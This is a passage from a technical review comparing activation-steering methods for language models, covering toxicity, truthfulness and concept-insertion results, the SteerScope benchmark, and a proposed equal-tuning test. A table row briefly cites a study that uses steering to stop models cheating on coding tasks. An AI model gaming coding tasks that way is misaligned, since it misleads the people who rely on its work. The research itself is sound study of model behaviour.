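| Llama 3.2 1B | 4.40 ± 0.84 (8.9) | 0.18 ± 0.08 (31.9) | 3.10 ± 0.42 (10.1) | 0.04 ± 0.05 (11.9) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 4.16 ± 0.54 (9.0) | 0.50 ± 0.24 (8.7) | 0.92 ± 0.27 (8.8) | 0.18 ± 0.08 (12.3) |
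| Qwen2.5 3B | 3.40 ± 0.26 (9.0) | 0.04 ± 0.05 (23.0) | 0.62 ± 0.20 (10.0) | 0.12 ± 0.18 (22.4) |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.14 ± 0.75 (6.7) | 0.72 ± 0.23 (7.9) | 1.04 ± 0.38 (7.5) | 0.12 ± 0.11 (8.4) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.26 ± 0.27 (8.3) | 0.78 ± 0.25 (8.0) | 1.20 ± 0.50 (8.1) | 0.14 ± 0.05 (9.9) |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.26 ± 0.41 (8.3) | 3.64 ± 0.51 (10.0) | 0.78 ± 0.33 (8.9) | 0.12 ± 0.08 (9.0) |

On both Gemma models and Llama 3 8B, Mean-AcT had slightly lower toxicity than Linear-AcT, but the error bars overlap. Perplexity was also similar, so rescaling shows no clear benefit on these three models. On Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 3B, Mean-AcT reduced toxicity much more but also damaged the text much more. Skifstad and colleagues tuned each method separately, mainly for low toxicity and varied wording, so the results on these two models don't show which method does less damage for the same reduction in toxicity.

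Qwen2.5 14B is the only model on which rescaling clearly helped. Mean-AcT raised perplexity without reducing toxicity, while Linear-AcT cut toxicity by three-quarters with less damage. This result needs some caution, because Mean-AcT and another baseline have identical MMLU scores and error bars on that model, which suggests a copying error.

In the toxicity test, all three methods kept MMLU scores within 1.3 points of the unsteered score on every model. The next table shows the TruthfulQA product score for written answers when the same methods steered toward truthfulness.

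| Model | Unsteered | Mean-AcT | Linear-AcT | A-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 40.2 ± 0.3 | 44.9 ± 1.4 | 44.3 ± 0.2 | 58.0 ± 1.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.6 ± 1.1 | 50.1 ± 1.2 | 50.1 ± 1.6 | 67.8 ± 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 41.6 ± 1.2 | 51.7 ± 1.9 | 51.4 ± 1.6 | 60.6 ± 1.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 46.2 ± 0.7 | 47.0 ± 2.2 | 50.1 ± 1.6 | 63.6 ± 1.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 41.5 ± 0.8 | 53.9 ± 1.8 | 56.2 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.0 |
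| Qwen2.5 14B | 53.2 ± 0.5 | 55.8 ± 1.0 | 53.7 ± 0.9 | 76.3 ± 0.9 |

The MMLU scores with the same truthfulness steering were:

| Model | Unsteered | Mean-AcT | Linear-AcT | A-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 29.6 ± 1.3 | 33.7 ± 1.7 | 34.4 ± 1.6 | 29.8 ± 0.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 51.9 ± 1.6 | 55.5 ± 1.6 | 54.9 ± 3.0 | 48.8 ± 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 67.8 ± 1.2 | 67.1 ± 1.1 | 67.2 ± 1.1 | 65.4 ± 1.1 |
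| Llama 3 8B | 64.7 ± 2.0 | 67.0 ± 0.7 | 66.2 ± 1.4 | 65.0 ± 1.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 71.7 ± 1.6 | 71.8 ± 1.8 | 72.2 ± 1.8 | 70.1 ± 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 78.8 ± 0.0 | 80.3 ± 1.1 | 78.6 ± 1.7 | 71.7 ± 1.4 |

Mean-AcT and Linear-AcT scored within a point of each other on truthfulness for the three smallest models. Linear-AcT led on Gemma 2 9B, and Mean-AcT led on Qwen2.5 14B. The Linear-AcT entry for Llama 3 8B is probably wrong, because all its truthfulness figures, including the error bars, match those for Gemma 2 2B. On MMLU, every gap between the two methods is within the error bars.

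A-LQR had a much larger effect on truthfulness than either AcT method, but it lowered MMLU scores by 7 points on Qwen2.5 14B and 3 points on Gemma 2 2B. On Gemma 2 2B, its toxicity was also lower, but its perplexity was higher. Its best toxicity result was on Qwen2.5 14B, with far less toxicity than Linear-AcT at almost the same perplexity. A simpler controller with the same targets also beat both AcT methods on truthfulness for all six models, though only narrowly on Qwen2.5 3B. Adapting the push to each activation's current component therefore seems to increase the effect more than matching the spread does.

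### Testing the shift, the spread and the pairing separately

To test unequal spread, researchers could change Linear-AcT gradually into Mean-AcT. With ω for Linear-AcT's fitted slope, each coordinate a would become

a′ = μₜ + (1 + t(ω − 1))(a − μₛ)

At t = 0 this only shifts the activations, and at t = 1 it also rescales them. Every value of t gives the source activations the same mean, so any difference must come from the spread. Researchers would match the change in behaviour across values of t and measure the damage as in the experiment proposed for the norm. If rescaling protects the output, damage should fall as t rises from 0 to 1.

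Maps that use clusters need a different test. Makarov suggests replacing the selective map with a single vector equal to the average shift it applies. If that vector did as little damage at equal effect, the map's benefit would come from a better direction rather than from treating tokens differently. If the selective map still did less damage, the next test would keep its clusters, their sizes and the narrow routing, but pair the clusters at random. The displacements would still average to the mean difference, so only the pairing would change.

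Even if random pairing does worse than optimal transport, that wouldn't prove optimal transport is necessary, since sending each cluster to its nearest neighbour might work equally well. Nearest-neighbour matching did almost as well in the CHaRS paper's own test on harmful requests. Another test could skip the pairing and compute a separate mean difference within each cluster of tokens. All of these tests should use new prompts, because Makarov chose the selective map's settings partly from pilot runs on the same prompts later used to measure its success.

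## Do the alternatives win when all methods take the same test?

Most of the comparisons so far come from researchers testing their own new method against a few older ones. In a shared test, one team runs many methods on the same task with the same data. The largest shared test so far is SteerScope, which Yang and colleagues released in October 2026. Plain addition did much better on it than the one rotation method they ran, although some settings may have put rotation at a disadvantage.

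### SteerScope

Yang and colleagues tested 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each method had to bring each of 500 concepts into the model's replies to everyday requests. For each concept, another model (DeepSeek-V3.2) wrote 72 pairs of replies to the same requests, with the concept in only one reply of each pair. Having one model write both replies removes a disadvantage that mean-difference addition had in *AxBench*, where different models wrote the replies with and without the concept. But the instructions for the replies with the concept allowed text that was "not fully coherent", so directions computed from these pairs may include some incoherence.

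Most methods with an adjustable strength ran at 14 strengths. One of the 15 metrics is the effect itself, measured by the same concept grade from 0 to 2 as in *AxBench*. Three others cover transfer to other languages and dependence on the training data. The remaining eleven measure side effects:

- fluency and relevance, also graded as in *AxBench*
- MMLU, SuperGLUE (language understanding), MATH (easy problems only) and IFEval
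- TruthfulQA and two measures of social bias
- how often the model answers harmful requests, and how often it refuses harmless ones

For a metric where higher is better, the damage is

d = (unsteered score − steered score) / (range of the metric)

and the sign flips where lower is better. The composite side effect is the average of the eleven values of d, so a composite of 0.10 is an average loss of a tenth of each metric's range.

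An average over so many metrics can hide a large drop in fluency. If fluency fell from 1.9 to 1.1 and nothing else changed, d would be 0.40 for fluency, but the composite would be only 0.036. Two of the metrics could even improve as the text becomes incoherent, since gibberish neither answers harmful requests nor refuses harmless ones.

The main finding is that no activation method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting while also having a lower composite side effect. The composite weights its eleven metrics equally, so Yang and colleagues tested whether the result depended on this by drawing a million random sets of weights. When all sets of weights were equally likely, no competitor beat prompting on both counts in 99.83% of draws for the smaller model and 99.92% for the larger one. These shares fell to 89% and 92% when most of the weight went to a few metrics, so someone who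 cares about only one or two kinds of damage is more likely to find a steering method that beats prompting.

A method called A-PSR expressed the concept more strongly than prompting but did more damage. A-PSR, introduced in *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026), trains steering vectors to imitate the effect of a prompt. It edits every layer and varies the size of the edit from token to token. At its best strength, it raised the concept grade by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12.

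### Addition against the other training-free methods

The language test gives the most useful figures on whether rotation damages the output less than addition does, which the comparison with prompting doesn't show. For this test, Yang and colleagues fixed each method at the one strength that gave it the highest overall score, then ran it on 50 concepts with 20 English requests per concept. All figures in the table are changes from the unsteered model, on scales from 0 to 2. The random control adds a vector made the same way as the mean difference, but from a random split of the training replies.

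| Method | Concept gain, 2B | Fluency loss, 2B | Overall gain, 2B | Concept gain, 9B | Fluency loss, 9B | Overall gain, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.957 | 0.014 | 0.844 | 1.084 | 0.042 | 1.028 |
| A-PSR | 1.312 | 0.068 | 0.947 | 1.410 | 0.104 | 1.180 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.683 | 0.206 | 0.449 | 1.241 | 0.218 | 0.576 |
| Mean-difference addition | 0.314 | 0.260 | 0.219 | 0.457 | 0.138 | 0.346 |
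| HiDRA | 0.074 | 0.190 | 0.042 | 0.266 | 0.294 | 0.121 |
| ODESteer | 0.041 | 0.169 | 0.031 | 0.046 | 0.180 | 0.037 |
| Spherical Steering | 0.083 | 0.226 | 0.054 | 0.031 | 0.073 | 0.022 |
| Random control | 0.001 | 0.004 | −0.006 | 0.034 | 0.026 | 0.027 |

HiDRA finds its steering direction after projecting activations into a space with more dimensions. ODESteer moves each activation along a curved path in ten small steps. Neither performed nearly as well as addition. At these settings, HiDRA had less effect than addition on the larger model and damaged both fluency and relevance more.

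On the smaller model, Spherical Steering reduced fluency almost as much as addition did but added only about a quarter as much of the concept. Addition weak enough to match that small effect would probably have done much less damage. On the larger model, rotation had no more effect than the random control.

The trained methods generally had better trade-offs than the training-free ones. On the larger model, A-PSR beat mean-difference addition in every respect, with three times the concept gain and about half the loss of relevance (0.198 against 0.379). But A-PSR and ReFT-r1 also steer by adding vectors, so their lead over mean-difference addition comes from how they find the vector and set its size, not from replacing addition with another operation.

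Addition's advantage over rotation was weaker on the smaller model. In a test with only 24 training replies per concept, addition's average overall gain was 0.21 on the larger model but 0.03 on the smaller one. Spherical Steering's gain was almost zero on both. Addition also did more damage when the requests were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish. On the smaller model, its concept gain hardly changed, but its fluency loss rose from 0.26 to 0.58. Rotation's fluency loss stayed at 0.23, but it had less than a sixth of addition's effect.

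### Was the test fair to rotation?

Rotation may have done poorly partly because of its settings. Yang and colleagues tried 14 rotation strengths, up to the maximum of 1, but fixed the two settings of the method's gate, κ at 20 and β at 0.1. With these values, the published formula rotates only tokens whose cosine with the steering direction is below −0.005. A token with a cosine of 0 therefore doesn't move, but at a strength of 0.4, one with a cosine of −0.05 moves 29% of the way to the steering direction.

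This gate makes sense when the direction separates correct answers from incorrect ones and the aim is to fix the incorrect ones. It suits concept insertion less well, because activations that are neutral on the concept still need to be steered toward it. If the gate blocked most tokens, that would explain why rotation had so little effect on the larger model. It would explain less about the smaller model, where rotation lowered fluency by 0.226 points and so must have changed many tokens substantially. Mean-difference addition has no secondary settings like this that could be chosen badly.

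The choice of layer may also have held addition back. All methods that edit a single place used layer 20, to match earlier work on three of the trained methods. That is 77% of the way through the smaller model and 48% of the way through the larger one. In *AxBench*, addition worked much better at layer 10 than at layer 20 of the same small model.

A second rotation method, Angular Steering, also did poorly at inserting concepts, in a study with more tuning. Xenos and colleagues tuned it separately for each concept, and on Qwen3-8B it scored 0.29, compared with 0.15 for the unsteered model and 0.41 for mean-difference addition. Rotation therefore seems weak at this task, and not only because of one badly chosen gate.

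SteerScope lists Angular Steering in its catalogue of methods but doesn't test it, nor does it test Linear-AcT or capping. Its results are therefore evidence against one form of rotation, but not for or against transport or thresholds.

### Choosing between two answers

You and colleagues found rotation's largest leads on multiple-choice questions, which SteerScope uses only to measure damage. In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on a task closer to multiple choice. They steered models toward 20 human values, such as achievement, tradition and concern for nature, and measured how much more often the models then chose an answer reflecting the value over a neutral one. They picked the layer where the two kinds of answer were easiest to tell apart, and tuned each method's settings on validation data. The table shows the gain in percentage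 points on the base versions of two models.

| Method | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference addition | 11.74 | 17.64 |
| Sparse-feature steering | 10.03 | 19.87 |
| ODESteer | 9.70 | 6.60 |
| Spherical Steering | 9.38 | 17.57 |
| OPT (trained vector) | 9.57 | 6.03 |
| BiPO (trained vector) | 8.87 | 6.30 |

Sparse-feature steering builds its direction from the features of a sparse autoencoder. Rotation tied with addition on Llama and trailed it by 2.4 points on Qwen. The study held out a tenth of its 200 examples per value for testing, or about 400 questions in all, so the gap on Qwen is roughly nine questions and could easily be chance. Rotation had led addition by 14 points on TruthfulQA, but it had no lead here, even though this study tuned rotation and used a suitable kind of task.

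Abootorabi and colleagues didn't measure fluency or general ability, so their results can't show which method does less damage. They did measure how steering toward one value changed the model's choices on the other 19. The psychological theory behind the list arranges the values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. The methods that compute directions from activations, including addition and rotation, tended to raise neighbouring values and lower opposing ones. The vectors trained directly on answers followed this pattern much less, and on Llama they reversed it. Trained methods may therefore have less predictable side effects, which SteerScope's composite wouldn't reveal.

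### How the protocols differ

The main controlled comparisons tested different models on different tasks, and edited different layers.

| Study | Model size (parameters) | Layers edited | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 2 and 9 billion | Layer 20 for most methods | Bring a concept into replies |
| Xenos and colleagues | 8 to 9 billion | One, but several for Linear-AcT | Concepts, personality, emotions, truthfulness |
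| Abootorabi and colleagues | 8 to 9 billion | One | Choose between two answers |
| Aparin and Gaintseva | 1 to 70 billion | One, about three-quarters through | Truthfulness, sentiment, toxicity |
| Herbster and colleagues | 27 and 70 billion | One, chosen for each rule | Restore honesty or compassion |
| Meek and colleagues | 27 billion | Layer 35 | Stop cheating on coding tasks |
| Makarov | 2 to 3 billion | One, or all | Reduce toxicity |

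They also differed in how they tuned plain addition, how they chose the strengths to compare, and what they counted as damage.

| Study | Tuning of addition | Strengths compared | Damage measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 14 strengths | Whole range, then one strength for all concepts | Eleven metrics |
| Xenos and colleagues | Strength, for each concept | Best score, or most effect above a fluency limit | Fluency and relevance |
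| Abootorabi and colleagues | Layer and strength | Best for each method | None |
| Aparin and Gaintseva | Strength only | Equal average concept score | Perplexity on Wikipedia, MMLU |
| Herbster and colleagues | Layer and strength | Most effect with 90% of normal coherence | Coherence, repetition, MMLU, AlpacaEval |
| Meek and colleagues | A few strengths | Several, some with nearly equal effect | Original coding tasks, unusable replies |
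| Makarov | Strength only | Equal toxicity | Perplexity, repetition |

Several of these differences can reverse a ranking. Xenos and colleagues ran the same methods on personality traits and on emotions, and found that changing the task was enough to do so. The scores below are out of 100, again with fluency and relevance above 85.

| Model and task | Unsteered | Addition | Linear-AcT | Angular Steering |
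|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, personality | 66.9 | 75.2 | 82.9 | 68.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, personality | 67.7 | 77.2 | 81.6 | 70.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, emotions | 16.5 | 58.6 | 50.0 | 18.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, emotions | 19.7 | 61.9 | 50.9 | 22.3 |

On both models, Linear-AcT, the transport method, beat addition on personality but lost to it on emotions, so testing only one of the two tasks would have given a misleading picture of transport. Angular Steering came last each time.

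Which method wins can depend just as much on the model. SteerScope includes SSV, a vector trained on example replies and added to the model's activations. SSV beat mean-difference addition on the 2-billion-parameter model, with an overall gain of 0.359 against 0.219, but did much worse on the 9-billion-parameter model, with 0.057 against 0.346. Both comparisons used the same tasks and layer 20, although that layer is at a different relative depth in each model.

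The number of layers edited can also change which method wins. On the smaller model, A-PSR, which uses every layer, had an overall gain of 0.947, compared with 0.449 for ReFT-r1 and 0.321 for S-PSR, the single-layer version of A-PSR. This makes it hard to interpret comparisons between Linear-AcT, which usually edits many layers, and addition at one layer.

The evidence is also mixed on whether training helps. In the human-values study, the trained vectors OPT and BiPO did worse than mean-difference addition, by more than 11 points on Llama, but most trained methods in SteerScope did better than it. The two studies used different methods, training objectives and tasks, so it isn't clear which difference caused the conflicting results.

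No single measure of damage is reliably the most sensitive. In the experiments of Izawa and colleagues, replies became incoherent while MMLU scores hardly changed. But when Herbster and colleagues applied honesty steering to Llama-3.3-70B, using their rule that moves activations to a fixed target, MMLU scores fell more than scores on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, which also fell. The ranking of methods in SteerScope also depended on the metric. On the larger model the metrics mostly agreed, except that the ranking by refusals of harmless requests correlated weakly or negatively with most of the others.

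*FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests each method at one fixed setting, which must control the behaviour, preserve general ability and withstand changes to the prompt, all at once. This is close to how people would use steering, since a deployed model runs at one setting, but a good method can also fail because its setting was chosen badly. Similarly, the reused angle in *Selective Steering* made one rotation formula look useless.

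Better tuning alone probably wouldn't make rotation better than addition at inserting concepts, because rotation's overall gain in SteerScope was at most a quarter of addition's. The gaps between addition and transport are much smaller, and which method does better depends on the task, so a different protocol could easily produce a different winner.

### What fluency and MMLU miss

Two methods could score the same on fluency and MMLU but change the model's behaviour in very different ways. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how much plain addition can change behaviour. They used a list of 67 behaviours, including showing empathy, disclosing uncertainty, giving examples and refusing risky requests. They steered three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters along the mean-difference direction for one behaviour at a time. A judge model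 then graded every reply on all 67 behaviours, using a scale from 1 to 4 for nearly all of them.

To keep the text readable, they first found the widest range of strengths for each direction at which steering raised the perplexity of every sampled text by no more than 20% and didn't make the text highly repetitive. By the usual fluency measures, steering within this range does little harm.

Even so, between 33% and 50% of the pairs of behaviours showed a statistically significant side effect, depending on the model. Steering one behaviour changed 22 to 33 others on average. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, while a random direction changed scores by about 0.007. These changes are measured from the strongest negative steering to the strongest positive, so a user who steers in one direction from zero would see about half the change.

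Some of the changes were much larger. On Gemma-3-4B, steering toward clear explanations of policy raised initiative, meaning unrequested suggestions and next steps, by 1.09 points. Steering toward minimal answers lowered the use of examples by 0.92 points. Neither change should lower a fluency score. MMLU records only which option the model picks, so it can't detect a change in how much the model explains or how readily it expresses uncertainty.

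About 64% of the variation followed a single pattern, in which replies became either more elaborate or more terse. This makes the number of side effects less worrying, since a user may not mind a few extra examples. But about half of the significant effects remained largely unchanged after Ong and colleagues removed this pattern. It also isn't safe to infer side effects from the steering vector alone, because the cosine between a steering vector and the model's refusal direction showed no positive correlation with the vector's measured effect on refusals.

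The judge's grades are the weak point of the study. A second judge model agreed closely with the first, but when a human rated 15 of the behaviours, the human and the judge agreed well enough to meet the study's target on only four. The finding that side effects are widespread is well supported, because random directions produced almost none, but the size of any particular side effect is less certain.

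Ong and colleagues tested only addition. Mild rotation is nearly the same edit as addition, so its side effects should be similar when both have the same steering effect. A floor or ceiling might cause fewer side effects because it can leave many tokens unchanged. Repeating the experiment with rotation and with a floor or ceiling would test both predictions, and we would probably learn more about the alternatives from it than from another MMLU evaluation.

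### A shared test with equal tuning

A decisive test would need two stages, one to compare the formulas and one to compare complete methods.

In the first stage, every method would use the same training texts, layer and tokens. Researchers would cross three things:

- *The edit:* addition, rotation to a target score, or setting the component along the direction to a fixed value.
- *The direction:* the ordinary mean difference, or the cleaned version from Xenos and colleagues.
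- *The tokens:* all of them, or only those below a threshold.

That makes 12 combinations. Fixing the component only for tokens below the threshold is the same as setting a floor. Linear-AcT fits a map instead of using a direction, so it would add two more combinations, one with the threshold and one without. If rotation beat addition only when rotation had the threshold, the advantage would be due to the threshold.

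In the second stage, researchers would let each method use its preferred layers and secondary settings, but give every method the same number of tuning runs. They could use these runs to adjust Spherical Steering's gate, for example, or to try to find the best layer for addition. A floor or ceiling has a threshold instead of a strength. Meek and colleagues note that a stronger effect from a floor or ceiling comes with a larger footprint, so researchers would need to sweep the threshold just as they sweep the strength of addition.

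Both stages should compare methods at equal effect. Researchers could measure how much a good prompt changes the behaviour, then find the settings at which each method achieves 25%, 50% and 75% of that change. They would fix these settings on one set of prompts and measure the damage on another. Raj found a rank correlation of 0.945 between addition's effects on tuning data and on new data, so effects matched on the first set should remain roughly equal on the second.

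The tasks should include at least concept insertion, toxicity, honesty and an emotion, all tested in written replies, because the ranking of transport and addition has already changed between tasks. The models should come from several families and range from about 8 to 70 billion parameters. The measures of damage should include fluency, relevance, repetition over 20-turn conversations, GSM8K, MMLU and the 67 behaviours, reported separately, not averaged. Researchers should also separate prompts that call for steering from ordinary ones, since a threshold gives selective methods an obvious advantage on ordinary prompts.

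The benchmarks would need many more questions than most of these studies used. Suppose two methods are equally accurate but differ on 10% of the questions, with one right and the other wrong. With n questions, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is

√(0.10 / n)

With 100 questions, as in several of the rotation papers, the standard error is 3.2 percentage points and the 95% interval is about ±6 points. With 1,500 questions, the interval is ±1.6 points, narrow enough to establish that two methods differ by less than 3 points. Researchers should set that margin before the run, as Makarov did, so that they can count a tie as a result.
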